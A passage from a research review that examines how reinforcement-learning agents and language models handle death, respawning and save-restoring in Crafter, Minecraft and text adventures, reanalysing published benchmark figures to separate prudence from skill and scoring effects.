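The first agents scored far below expert human players, who scored 50.5% in Hafner's 2021 tests. The best agent, DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and uses it to plan, scored 10.0%. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, scored 4.6%.

Hafner then trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, fifty times the standard amount, and watched it play. At night the agent hid in caves to avoid zombies. It also dug its own caves and closed the entrances with stones. It blocked arrows with stones, and it sometimes planted many saplings, defended them from monsters and ate the fruit.

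These are the clearest signs of protective behaviour in the early work on Crafter, and the agent learned this behaviour without any penalty for death beyond the lost health. However, Hafner doesn't report how often it occurred or how long the characters lived. A shelter prevents wounds as well as death, so the agent may have built it to avoid the 0.1 penalty for each lost health point, to protect its future achievements, or both. Training the same agent without the health reward would help to separate these explanations.

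Hafner also trained two agents with no reward from the game, only a bonus for finding things that were new to them. They drank water in about half of their episodes, compared with 9% for an agent that acted at random. Hafner suggests that one of them, Plan2Explore, looked for food and fought monsters to survive longer. The figures give this little support, since it ate a cow in 0.7% of episodes and the random agent did so in 0.4%. The two agents may have drunk water only because it was new to them. Both also counted future bonuses beyond the end of the episode, as the curious NetHack agents did, so they had less reason to stay alive to make new discoveries.

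Achievements that sound like signs of prudence can also be misleading. One of the 22 is waking up safely after sleeping, which the random agent managed in 94% of its episodes and human experts in only 73%. Eating a ripe plant is a better sign of planning, because the player has to plant a sapling and keep it safe. The experts did this in 8% of their episodes, and DreamerV2 did it in 0.1% of its episodes in the standard test. But an agent can plant a sapling, wander off and happen to find it ripe later.

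By 2022, Stanić and colleagues had raised PPO's standard score to 10.3% by adjusting its training settings. A version with a larger network reached 30.5% after 20 million steps and could unlock every achievement except collecting a diamond, though not regularly. The researchers did not measure survival, but they varied the level of danger in some tests.

One test placed agents trained in the ordinary game in worlds with about four times as many enemies, trees, cows and coal deposits. The average scores of all six kinds of agent stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the extra resources apparently made up for the extra enemies in the score. In a harsher test, agents moved from worlds with plenty of resources and few enemies to worlds with few resources and many enemies, and their scores fell from around 15–18% to 3–5%. Many characters may have died early, but having 52 trees instead of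 764 would also lower the score of an agent that never died.

### Adding a penalty for death

*CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) provides much better evidence about survival. It uses Craftax-Classic, a faster reimplementation of Crafter with closely matched rules and the same 22 achievements. Park, Cho and Ahn trained expert agents by reinforcement learning, recorded their play, and trained new agents to imitate the recordings. Some of the experts lost 10 points of reward whenever they died.

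The table shows how the imitators played over 100 episodes each. They received no reward themselves, so differences between them came from the experts they copied.

| Reward that trained the expert | Imitator's Crafter score | Imitator's average episode |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 77.7% | 324 steps |
| Standard reward, with a penalty of 10 for death | 97.8% | 7,191 steps |
| The same penalty, plus 0.1 for each item gained | 94.2% | 5,398 steps |

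The penalty multiplied the imitators' average lifespan by about 22. The published error for the first row is so small that none of its 100 episodes could have reached the 10,000-step limit, so every character must have died. If the chance of dying was the same at every step, it was about 1 in 320 in the first row and about 1 in 14,000 in the second, more than 40 times lower.

We would expect this result from the calculation of how much reward an agent loses by dying. When no achievements are left, the penalty raises that loss from 0.9 to 10.9. An agent that would have accepted certain death for its last achievement should now accept a risk of no more than about 9%, because the extra caution increases its expected reward and not because it is averse to risk.

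Park and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the expert ends its runs early once it can unlock nothing more. This can't be the whole explanation, because dying still reduces the reward by 0.9 at that point, while staying alive at full health doesn't reduce it. A perfectly trained agent would therefore choose to live. The expert may have taken big risks to get its last few achievements quickly, or it may never have learned to look after itself for long because doing so added so little reward. Park and colleagues do not report what killed the characters, which would help to decide between these explanations.

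The imitators of this expert scored 77.7%, so they often missed some achievements too. Discounting may be why the expert did not live long enough to get them. Park and colleagues trained their experts with a discount factor of 0.99, and their longer-lived experts took 712 steps to collect a typical diamond. For a character on step 324, a diamond nearly 400 steps away is worth only about 0.02, or a fifth of a health point. Park and colleagues note that longer survival let the penalised expert go after delayed rewards such as diamonds and ripening crops. The penalty therefore improved the score as well as the length of life, even though the score gives no credit for surviving.

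Skill mattered too. Park and colleagues also made imitators from earlier versions of the expert with the death penalty.

| Expert's training, in steps | Imitator's Crafter score | Imitator's average episode |
|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 64.8% | 436 steps |
| 1 billion | 92.9% | 5,527 steps |
| 10 billion | 97.8% | 7,191 steps |

All three experts faced the same penalty for dying, but agents that imitated the first expert died almost as early as agents that imitated an expert with no penalty. The first expert had not yet learned how to survive, so its imitators might have looked careless to an observer when they were only copying what it did.

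Their deaths also came at similar times. The published error implies that episode lengths typically varied by only about 20 steps around the average of 436. Random monster attacks would normally spread the deaths out much more. A regular cause, such as running out of food, water or energy, would fit better, although this is an inference from one error figure.

Across the two tables, the agent with the higher Crafter score survived for fewer steps. The agent that imitated the unpenalised expert scored 77.7% and survived for 324 steps, while the one that imitated the early penalised expert scored 64.8% and survived for 436. The experts differed in how far their training had progressed as well as in their rewards, so this comparison can't show that a shorter life caused the higher score.

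The experts with the penalty developed protective habits much like those Hafner saw. One, for example, built a shelter on the water when low on energy, where it could sleep away from monsters. Of the 20,000 recorded runs, half from each of the last two experts in the first table, 69% lasted to the step limit. The characters did nothing on about half of the recorded steps, and they were asleep for almost half of those idle steps. Part of the long average life is waiting, which makes sense for an agent that has little left to gain and would lose 10 points by dying.

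### Language models in Crafter

The language models in the tests that follow were not trained on Crafter's reward, so its small penalty for death can't explain how they played. The scoring rules still affect how the results look.

*SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used a scoring rule that depends heavily on survival. It counted the achievements a character had unlocked at every step and added up these counts over the whole game. Read literally, this rule keeps giving a character points for old achievements as long as it lives. A character that unlocks ten achievements by step 300 and then dies gets at most 3,000 points, while one that has unlocked only five by then but survives to step 10,000 gets at least 48,500. Under this rule, a character loses more future points by dying as it makes progress, whereas under Hafner's reward it loses fewer.

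The two versions of GPT-4 that Wu and colleagues tested reached 26% and 32% of the human score. The other models reached 7% or less. A low score could mean that a model died early or that it survived but unlocked few achievements, and the total alone doesn't show which.

BALROG scores a model on Crafter by the share of the 22 achievements it unlocks in a run, averaged over ten runs, and gives no credit for survival. In 2024, GPT-4o did best from text alone, with 33.1%, or about 7.3 achievements. The best average for any model that also received images was 37.3%. Hafner's success rates work out to about 13.9 achievements per game for human experts, 7.8 for DreamerV2 over its standard million steps of training, and 2.3 for random play. Without practice, GPT-4o did about as well as DreamerV2 did on average during that training.

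Paglieri and colleagues found that the models could collect wood, make tools, drink and fight, but failed to build shelters against the dangers of the night. This may not have been imprudence. Each model's instructions were to get as far as possible by completing all the achievements, and to sleep when energy was below the maximum, with no mention of death or zombies at night. A model that followed them might lie down in an open field without knowing the danger. Models may also have understood the danger but been unable to arrange stones into a shelter. A breakdown of the Crafter runs by cause of death might have shown how many characters died in their sleep, but Paglieri and colleagues do not give one.

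Park and colleagues gave a more recent model, Qwen3.5-27B, 300 steps to make an iron pickaxe or an iron sword, or 500 to collect a diamond. When the model chose every action itself, it failed in all 100 attempts at each goal. When it only planned the next task and left the movements to a controller trained on the experts' play, it made the pickaxe in 22% of attempts and the sword in 41%, and collected the diamond in 7%. The same controller did as well or better on all three goals with a hand-written planner in place of the language model.

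A trial counted as a success as soon as the character had the item, even if the character died right afterward, so these success rates are weak evidence of caution. If the characters protected themselves along the way, this may well have come from the controller, which had learned from experts penalized 10 points for each death.

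## Minecraft, where the player usually comes back

Crafter is a simplified Minecraft with a harsher penalty for death. In Minecraft's ordinary survival mode, a character that dies drops everything it carries and respawns in the same world, near where it first appeared or at the last bed it used. Its buildings, tunnels and chests remain. The player has a few minutes to return and collect the dropped items, unless lava or an explosion destroys them first. In hardcore mode, which is locked to the hardest difficulty, a player who dies can't respawn and can only look around the world as a spectator.

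The best strategy can differ between the two modes. Suppose a quick route to a resource takes 5 minutes and kills the character 30% of the time, while a safe route takes 12 minutes. If replacing the lost tools after a death takes 10 minutes, the average time by the quick route, counting repeated attempts, is $T = 5 + 0.3(10 + T)$, or about 11.4 minutes. A player who can respawn should therefore take the quick route. In hardcore mode, the quick route would save a few minutes but end 30% of runs.

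With respawning, the better route also depends on what the character is carrying. If its tools would take 15 minutes to replace, the quick route averages 13.6 minutes and the safe one is better. A player can leave valuables in a chest before a dangerous trip, so that dying is just as likely but loses them less.

### What benchmarks do about a death

In the *MCU* benchmark (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an agent that dies loses all its items and respawns near its starting point or at the last place where it tried to sleep. It remembers the death, so it can act differently afterwards. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, then grades a video of the run on six qualities: progress on the task, control of actions, use of materials, efficiency, recognition of errors and creativity.

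Survival is not one of the six graded criteria, so the grades don't show how often agents died. A death may still lower the grade for progress or efficiency by delaying the agent, and the grader might treat walking into the same lava twice as a failure to recognise an error.

The rule closely follows an earlier one in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), which trained agents on online videos of people playing. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) also lets agents respawn, so that every run gets the same amount of time and early deaths don't distort measurements of when agents finish. Its single tasks last only 30 seconds and its combined tasks 90, so an agent that dies and drops its tools may have no time to recover, even after respawning.

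*Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 video games, scores Minecraft by whether the agent gets a target item into its inventory. A death lowers that score only if it stops the agent from getting the item.

In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an episode ends when the character dies or after 30 minutes. The agent, DreamerV3, is a successor to DreamerV2, which Hafner tested on Crafter. It earns a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, loses 0.01 for each heart of health lost and gains 0.01 for each heart restored. The researchers did not investigate whether the health reward helped.

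A healthy character has ten hearts, so the health rewards over a fatal run add up to −0.1, compared with −0.9 in Crafter. Ignoring discounting, a character that expects to reach one more milestone if it lives should accept up to a 91% chance of dying afterwards to get the current one, compared with 53% in Crafter. Even though death ends its run, DreamerV3 therefore has very little reason to avoid it apart from the milestones it could still reach.

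The death rule can change the results considerably. Suppose the first death ends an episode, and three in eight episodes end early for this reason. If the risk of dying stayed constant, episodes twice as long would end early about 61% of the time. It is therefore hard to compare how often two agents find diamonds unless they played under the same death rule for the same length of time.

### Beating the game with 605 deaths

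In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents running on a Google model the single objective of defeating the Ender Dragon, which lives in a separate dimension called the End. The team succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes. Its characters died 605 times, about once every 11 minutes for each player, and the dragon killed them 69 times. The dragon's defeat was the only criterion in the instructions, so the team lost only time and belongings when a character died.

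The agents did try to protect valuable belongings. One drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, which open the way to the End. It and another agent told a third where the eyes lay and when they would vanish, and the third collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. Other losses were harder to reverse. An agent burned to death with twelve portions of blaze powder, an ingredient of the eyes, and the team needed more than six hours to bring any of the powder home. The team could go back for more, so these losses delayed the run by hours but did not end it.

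Sometimes the agents died on purpose. A character that jumps into the void around the End dies and wakes up in its bed, and human players also use this as a quick way home. About 17 and a half hours into the run, all four agents jumped within six minutes to empty the End so that a stuck dragon would reset. This would have ended the game for the whole team in hardcore mode, but it was sensible under the rules they had, so the total of 605 deaths is a poor measure of recklessness.

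Between attempts at the dragon, the agents wrote rules for themselves, such as never waiting on the platform where they arrived. These rules don't necessarily show growing caution, because they would be just as useful to a player who cared only about killing the dragon. The turning point came when one agent noticed that crystals on top of tall pillars kept healing the dragon, and worked out how to reach them by stacking dirt. The team then destroyed all ten crystals, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

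This was a single run on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. The server saved the world every five minutes and restored the latest save after a failure. It restarted six times, which may have undone some losses.

### Searching with and without knowledge of hidden blocks

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EviCraft*, set out to measure how well agents search for things they can't see, but some of their tests also record where the agents died and what killed them. In their benchmark, a language model writes short programs that call tools, such as one that collects a given type of block. The researchers compare two conditions:

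- In the seen-only condition, the tools know only about blocks and creatures that the character has seen or touched, and they forget them after 20 seconds out of sight.
- In the hidden-block condition, the tools also read everything in the area around the character, including ore buried in solid rock. A tool told to collect diamond ore can go straight to it.

The main Survival task gives an agent one hour of game time on Easy difficulty and lets it respawn after dying. The game pauses while the model generates a response, so a delay can't get the character killed. The score depends on the most advanced of 22 milestones the agent has ever reached, from 10 points for a log to 300 for opening the portal to the End. According to the instructions, this progress is not lost when items are "used up, dropped, or lost on death". A second task, Discovery, counts the different types of item an agent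 has held, and its instructions tell the agent that it does not need to keep them.

An agent that neglects its belongings in these tasks may simply be following the scoring rule, but it still loses time when it dies. In the seen-only condition, the three mid-sized models typically took 11 to 16 minutes to make an iron pickaxe, which players need for mining diamonds. A character that dies with its only pickaxe could spend up to a quarter of its hour replacing it. The agent can't judge precisely how much that delay matters, because the researchers do not tell it how long the run lasts.

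### When the first death ends the attempt

Yi and colleagues also split the Survival task into eleven stages and gave a fresh agent the supplies needed for each. An attempt ended when the agent reached the goal, died for the first time or ran out of time. If the same reading of the game showed both the goal and a death, the attempt counted as a death. This rule is stricter than the one in the Crafter tests, which gave full credit to a character that died a moment after succeeding.

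The model DeepSeek v4.1 Flash made 30 attempts at each stage in each condition. It never died in the first four stages, which involve wood, stone and simple tools. The later stages take the character underground and then into the Nether, a hostile dimension with lakes of lava. There it must find a fortress and kill blazes, flying monsters that throw fireballs and drop rods that players make into blaze powder.

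| Goal of the stage | Seen-only: succeeded, died, ran out of time | Hidden-block: succeeded, died, ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 15, 9, 6 | 30, 0, 0 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 11, 1, 18 | 30, 0, 0 |
| Obsidian | 8, 3, 19 | 19, 8, 3 |
| Enter the Nether | 28, 2, 0 | 29, 1, 0 |
| Find a fortress | 7, 19, 4 | 23, 7, 0 |
| Blaze powder | 2, 28, 0 | 7, 23, 0 |
| Open the End portal | 0, 1, 29 | 23, 6, 1 |

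The blaze-powder stage caused by far the most deaths, 28 in the seen-only condition and 23 in the hidden-block condition. Another model, GLM 5.3 Flash, succeeded in only 2 and 3 of its 30 attempts at this stage and died in the rest.

Finding a fortress came next, with 19 deaths in the seen-only condition and 7 in the other. Yi and colleagues think the seen-only agents died more often there because they spent longer searching among dangers. Longer searches could also explain the iron stage, where nine agents died in the seen-only condition and none in the other. An agent that searches faster can therefore die less often without being more cautious.

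On two stages, however, the agents that had to search died less often. Only one of the 30 died while trying to open the End portal, compared with six in the hidden-block condition, but the other 29 ran out of time. The pattern was similar on the obsidian stage. Agents that knew where to go probably died more often because more of them reached the dangerous places. The low death counts in the seen-only condition therefore seem to result from poor searching and are not evidence of caution.

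Thirty human volunteers tried the diamond stage in the seen-only condition, using the same tools as the model. Twenty-two succeeded, eight ran out of time and none died. Since the model died only once in this stage, it and the volunteers differed mainly in how well they searched. The volunteers did not attempt the blaze stage, where comparing them with the model would be more informative about how to survive.

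The stage results also show how respawning can hide danger. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash made the iron pickaxe in only half of its attempts in the seen-only condition, but in 92% of its full one-hour runs. If each attempt had an even chance of success, four independent attempts would give a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The full runs also allowed six times as long and covered ten worlds instead of one, so we can't attribute the whole difference to respawning. But the full-run score alone gives little indication that nearly a third of the single attempts ended in death.

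### Poor fighting or a poor decision to fight

Yi and colleagues list the type of damage that took the character's last health. Each cell gives the seen-only figure first, then the hidden-block figure.

| Goal of the stage | Deaths | Monsters | Lava | Fire | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 9, 0 | 9, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Obsidian | 3, 8 | 0, 6 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Find a fortress | 19, 7 | 8, 5 | 5, 1 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
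| Blaze powder | 28, 23 | 20, 17 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| The other three stages | 4, 7 | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Monsters caused 73 of the 108 deaths. Yi and colleagues conclude that in the blaze stage, once an agent knows where its targets are, the bottleneck moves from finding them to fighting them. Agents that knew where the blazes were did reach them sooner. In attempts where a blaze's fireball hurt the character, the first hit typically came after about 37 seconds in the hidden-block condition and 67 seconds in the seen-only condition. But the success rate rose only from 2 in 30 to 7 in 30.

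The conclusion fits the hidden-block condition best. Fireballs hurt the character in 28 of those 30 attempts, so at least 21 of the 23 characters that died had been hurt by one. In the seen-only condition, 28 characters died, but fireballs hurt the character in only 17 attempts, so at least 11 died without being hurt by one. Some of these may have been fighting a blaze at close range, while others may have met a different monster or fallen into lava before they found a blaze.

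Fighting was a better choice than refusing to fight, even with the 77% chance of death in the hidden-block condition. The agent could hardly get blaze powder without killing a blaze, so hiding until time ran out would have scored nothing for the stage, and dying took away no points.

The agent may still have fought at the wrong moment or in the wrong way. It had an iron sword, an iron chestplate, a shield, a bow with 64 arrows, plenty of food and blocks to build with. It could have tried shooting from behind a wall, eating between fights or retreating when hurt. Faldor and colleagues describe agents that built a shelter beside the place where blazes appear, although those agents could die and keep learning how to use it.

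The table of causes doesn't show whether a character died from poor fighting or poor decisions. A death counts as a monster death if a monster struck the last blow, whether the character attacked at full health, attacked when nearly dead, or was trying to escape. Deaths in the other categories may also involve fights. A character that burned to death may have caught fire from a blaze's fireball, and one that died in lava may have been running from a monster.

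Another possible explanation is the way the model controls the character. The world stops while the model thinks, but the fight continues while its program runs. If the program attacks until the blaze is dead and never checks the character's health, the model may get no chance to retreat. That is partly a planning failure, since the model could have written the check. Yi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek v4.1 Flash in a harness that interrupts an action when the character takes new damage, but they used the full Survival task, whose score doesn't count deaths. Running the blaze stage in that harness would show how much of the problem comes from the method of control.

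To judge the model's decisions about when to fight, researchers would need to know the character's health and food when each fight began, who attacked first, and whether there was a safe way out. They could also have a skilled hand-written program do the fighting and let the model decide only when to start and stop. If deaths fell sharply, poor fighting would be the likely cause of the earlier ones, but if they stayed high, the model's timing would be a more likely cause.

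The iron stage would be a better place to look for unnecessary fights, because an agent can make an iron pickaxe without killing anything. Monsters caused all nine deaths there, and a log of who attacked first would show whether the agents had started fights they could have avoided.

### How an agent plays with only one life

A limited search of research papers from 2025 onwards found no test of an AI agent in hardcore mode. Hardcore mode is always on Hard difficulty, but the Gemini team and EviCraft's agents played on Easy. Faldor and colleagues mention two other reports of AI agents killing the dragon in 2026, one on Normal and one on Peaceful, so neither run was in hardcore mode. The search also found few counts of deaths and no study that totalled the equipment agents lost.

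DreamerV3's episodes and the EviCraft stages come closest to hardcore mode, because the first death ends the run. DreamerV3 could learn the consequences of death from thousands of training episodes. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash was not trained on the EviCraft stages, and the task instructions name only the goal, such as "Obtain blaze powder." Unless another part of the prompt included a warning, the model had no information that its first death would be final, so its behaviour can't show how it responds to permanent death.

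Minecraft would allow a clean test of that response. Until the character first dies, a hardcore world is as dangerous as an ordinary world on Hard difficulty with the same seed. Researchers could tell half of the agents that they will respawn and the other half that they have one life, score both groups by the furthest milestone reached, and compare their play up to the first death. If the agents with one life carried more food or retreated earlier, their caution would be a response to the death rule, and probably an instrumental one, because neither greater skill nor an easier world could explain the difference.

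## Text adventures with and without a way back

Text adventures usually let a player save at any point and later restore the game, including any lost items, which undoes mistakes more fully than respawning in Minecraft does. Researchers have tested the same language models on the same adventures with and without this option. The difference in results gives a rough idea of how much the models' mistakes hurt their performance.

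### Lasting losses in Zork

In Zork I, one of the earliest text adventures, the player explores an underground world in search of treasure. The way down leads through a dark cellar. *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020) explains that the player must light a lamp there immediately, because a monster called a grue kills anyone who explores the cellar in the dark. The player finds the lamp many steps earlier, in a different part of the game, and has no obvious use for it yet.

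The lamp also poses a slower danger because its battery drains while it is lit. Suppose the lamp has 200 turns of light left, and the player needs 180 turns in dark places to find the remaining treasures. If the player first wanders above ground for 30 turns with the lamp on, only 170 turns of light remain. Unless there is another source of light, the game becomes unwinnable on the 21st turn above ground, but the player could go on collecting treasure for a long time before finding out.

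Losing an item can have the same delayed effect. In *Wishbringer*, another classic adventure, the player can wish for rain only while holding an umbrella, so the official hint booklet advises players to keep it. A player who has left the umbrella out of reach has lost that power, though perhaps not the chance to win, and will notice only when rain would be useful.

### How agents in 2020 got past the grue

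Before 2020, several groups' reinforcement learning agents could not get past the cellar in Zork. The agents earned points on the way there, but none for lighting the lamp. An agent had to light it by chance and then survive until the next reward before it could learn that the lamp was useful. Even in a simplified version of the game's language, it had more than 100 million possible commands to choose from.

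Ammanabrolu and colleagues started from an agent called KG-A2C, which keeps a structured record of rooms and objects and scored 34 points on average. They added two ways of returning to earlier positions:

- In the chained version, an agent that goes 35 steps without a higher score counts as stuck. The software freezes what it has learned and trains a new agent from the highest-scoring position. If that fails, it tries again from one step earlier, going back as many as 40 positions.
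- In the exploring version, the software keeps an archive of positions. It repeatedly picks one, favouring those with higher scores, and lets the agent play 30 steps from there. Any new positions go into the archive.

The chained agent averaged 41.8 points and the exploring agent 44, and both got past the cellar. Without the record of rooms and objects, they scored 11.8 and 40, and neither got past the cellar.

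These agents solved the lamp puzzle, but their success can't show that they were cautious. Suppose an agent in the dark cellar picks at random from 50 commands, and only lighting the lamp saves it. It dies 98% of the time. But if the software puts it back in the cellar 200 times, there is a 98% chance that at least one attempt lights the lamp. The search keeps that attempt and continues from it. On the surviving path, the agent looks cautious because it lights the lamp as soon as it enters the cellar, but the search has discarded nearly 200 deaths.

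The grue carried a negative reward, so the agents may also have learned something about avoiding it. Researchers could test this by putting a trained agent into an unfamiliar game with dark rooms but no saved positions and seeing whether it lights a lamp before exploring.

### Resets and dead states in TALES

Later test suites gave language models less freedom to go back. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) combines 122 text games from five existing collections. It lists which collections restart the game after certain failures or commands, and which have unwinnable states, which it calls dead states.

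Every run stopped after 100 steps. The last column of the table subtracts the average walkthrough length from 100, which gives roughly the latest step at which an agent could start again and still finish.

| Collection | Games | Average walkthrough | Game resets | Dead states | Steps to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 14 steps | Yes | Yes | 86 |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33 steps | Yes | Yes | 67 |
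| ALFWorld | 12 | 6 steps | No | No | 94 |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 42 steps | Yes | Yes | 58 |
| Jericho | 54 | 87 steps | Yes | Yes | 13 |

ALFWorld consists of household tasks, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. It is the only collection in which an agent can't ruin its chances of completing a task, so it can't test caution about lasting losses. In ScienceWorld, a set of school science tasks, an agent can reset the game on command, so if it spoils an experiment halfway through, it usually has time to do it again.

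Jericho leaves agents much less room to start over. It contains games written for people, including Zork I. An agent that restarts a game of average length after step 13 no longer has time to finish it. The agents of 2025 were too far from finishing for this to matter much. The best one averaged about 13% of the available points.

A reset also helps only if the agent notices that it is in a dead state. Cui and colleagues describe weaker models that fell into loops in ScienceWorld, sometimes restarting the game repeatedly. Because these models were repeating the same failed actions, a count of their resets could be mistaken for evidence of careful error correction.

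In Zork I, some models did not understand that they needed a light source to deal with the grue. Cui and colleagues strongly suspect that the models' training data included records of people playing the game. If so, these failures resemble the knowing-doing gap in NetHack.

### What restoring added in TextQuests

*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 25 adventures from Infocom, the company behind Zork. The games can take people more than 30 hours. The software saves the game after every command, and the model can return to any earlier step by typing "restore" and the step's number. The general instructions describe this command and set the goal of finishing the game, but they don't mention death.

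A run lasts up to 500 steps, and the model can see the full history of its commands and the game's replies, including any it has undone. Restoring therefore reverses a loss in the game while the model keeps what it learned from it. The NetHack agents with a log also kept what they learned, but they could not undo the loss.

The progression score for each game is the largest share of important checkpoints the model had completed at any point in the run. As in BALROG, a later death doesn't lower the score, and neither does going back to an earlier step.

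Phan and colleagues report that after 500 steps, the runs with restoring were ahead by "more than 10%" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and by 6% for Grok 3 Mini. They don't state the unit, but these are probably percentage points, since the score is itself a percentage and they are describing the gap between two sets of scores. If they meant relative increases, the effect would be much smaller. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.6% with the official hints, and a 10% relative increase would account for only about 5.5 points of that.

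The researchers also don't specify whether the models in this comparison had the hints. The table shows the gains, assumed to be percentage points, as a share of each model's usual score with and without hints.

| Model | Score without hints | Score with hints | Gain from restoring | Gain as share of score without hints | Gain as share of score with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | Over 10 points | Over 43% | Over 16% |
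| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.7% | 57.2% | Over 10 points | Over 40% | Over 17% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 22.4% | 32.2% | 6 points | 27% | 19% |

Phan and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that restoring helps more as models become more capable. Without hints, Grok 3 Mini scored almost as well as the other two models, so it is hard to call it much less capable at that version of the task. With hints, it was clearly weaker, but restoring may have contributed about the same share of its score as of theirs. Three models are also very few, and the researchers give no margin of error for the gains. An average gain of 10 points over 25 games could come from five games in which the score rose by 50 points each.

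The models in this comparison are now old. GPT-5 scored highest in the 2025 results. Without hints, it reached 37.8% and finished none of the games, and with hints it reached 70.0% and finished five.

Newer models have improved on some text games. In December 2025, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led its ranking for text tasks, but only one of the five benchmarks averaged in that ranking covers text adventures. In 2026, James, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, described a success on a homemade adventure in which the player collects three keys to open a final door. The game has ten rooms, so it is much smaller than an Infocom game.

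Neither report compares play with and without restoring, which could help newer models either more or less than older ones. A better player makes fewer mistakes that need undoing, but it may also be better at noticing them and choosing which point to return to.

### What the gain includes

Phan and colleagues designed the restore command to imitate human players, who save their games so they can recover from death, escape when they are stuck, and try ideas without lasting consequences. The gain from restoring combines all of these uses, so a model that often dies through carelessness could gain the same 10 points as one that rarely dies but often experiments.

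Restoring can also make up for a poor sense of direction. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse the directions they had taken on the way up. A model in this position could return to the bottom with one restore command, but it would lose anything it had achieved since the save. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025), a summary of the project, adds that all the leading models had trouble in *Zork*'s maze. Any points a model gains by restoring to escape a maze are unrelated to danger.

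Unwinnable states are the hardest losses to repair this way. The model has to realise that the game is lost, work out which step caused it and return to a point before it. Suppose a model has wasted its lamp by step 100 and discovers this at step 400. It can go back, but it has only 100 steps left to redo 300 steps of play. If it blames the wrong mistake and returns to step 200, the game will still be unwinnable. The agents in LongPuzzleBench failed to recognise why they were stuck, so the restore command may do little to help many models recover from such losses.

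Faulty memory makes the task harder. In Zork I, models misremembered which room they had dropped a matchbook in. A model with a similar false memory about its lamp could easily choose the wrong step.

Researchers could separate some of these uses by checking what happened just before each restore. A death message would indicate recovery from death, and a long stretch without progress would suggest the model was stuck. Researchers could also run a version in which the software automatically undoes the last step after a death and allows no other restores. Any gain in that version would come from undoing deaths alone.

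### A careless player and a careful one

A careless player can gain much more from restoring than a careful one. Suppose an adventure is a long series of hazards, and a player has 500 turns to pass as many as possible. The careless player spends 5 turns on each hazard and has a 30% chance of dying there. The careful player examines everything first, so each hazard takes 15 turns, with a 5% chance of dying. If restoring is allowed, a player who dies loses the turns spent on that hazard plus one for the restore command.

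| Player | Average hazards passed without restoring | Average hazards passed with restoring |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 2.3 | 66 |
| Careful | 15.5 | 32 |

The careful player gets almost seven times as far as the careless one when restoring is impossible, but only half as far when it is possible. Taking care adds 10 turns at every hazard, while the careless player who can restore loses only about two and a half turns per hazard to deaths. A player who wants the highest score should therefore be careless in this game whenever restoring is possible.

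A death in TextQuests also has little effect on a model's score. When Phan and colleagues let GPT-5 continue from 500 to 800 steps without hints, its score rose by only 3.4 points, or about 0.01 points per step. At that rate, a death that wastes six steps loses less than a tenth of a point. Even at GPT-5's average rate over the first 500 steps, it loses less than half a point. A model that walks into obvious danger in TextQuests may just be testing what happens, at little loss to its score.

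A small gain from restoring doesn't necessarily mean that a model plays carefully, because a model that can't solve the next puzzle gains nothing from going back, however often it dies. Grok 3 Mini's smaller gain could mean that it made fewer fatal mistakes, or that it made just as many and still couldn't find the right solution after undoing them. Counting Grok 3 Mini's deaths in the runs without restoring would help to decide between these explanations.

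### Whether models change their play

A prudent player would take fewer risks after learning that it can't restore. The TextQuests comparison doesn't show whether models do this, because Phan and colleagues report only the progress scores of the two groups. They don't say what they told the models in the runs without restoring, or what happened when a character died in those runs.

Any such change in behaviour would also affect the size of the gain from restoring. In the example, a player who is careless when it can restore and careful when it can't would pass 66 hazards with restoring and 15.5 without. A player who is careless either way would pass 66 and 2.3, so the gain would appear larger for the player that failed to adapt.

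Researchers could measure the adaptation by adding a third group of runs, in which they tell the models that restoring is possible but end each run at the first death or the first attempt to restore. They would also end runs at the first death for the models told that they can't restore. If those models survived longer or got further than the third group, being told the rule must have changed how they played.

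With saved games, researchers could also narrow the test suggested for Minecraft's hardcore mode to a single decision. They could save a game just before a dangerous choice, such as going down into a dark cellar with the lamp off. They could then give a model that position a hundred times, telling it in half of the trials that it can restore later and in the other half that it can't. Most of these games leave little to chance, so the danger would be the same in every trial. If the model lit the lamp first in 90% of trials when told it couldn't restore, but in only 60% when told it could, the difference would show that it responds to permanence.

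Zork would be a poor choice for this test, because a model trained on text about the grue may light the lamp from memory under both instructions. A newly written adventure would avoid this problem.

The test should count what models do and give little weight to how they explain it. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?* (Tsai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a person passed messages between ChatGPT and Zork I. ChatGPT's first move was to open a mailbox, which it described as "a low-risk action". The only other choices on its list were to walk north, south or west, which would not have hurt the player either. ChatGPT could write about risk, but it had given up nothing to avoid one. By contrast, a model that stops to light the lamp in the cellar test uses a turn and some of the battery to stay safe.

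## Telling prudence from skill in the results

The main tests in the four games penalize death by very different amounts, and the penalty in training often differs from the one in the published score.

| Test | What ends the run | Permanent losses | Cost of death in training | Cost of death in the published score | Survival figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
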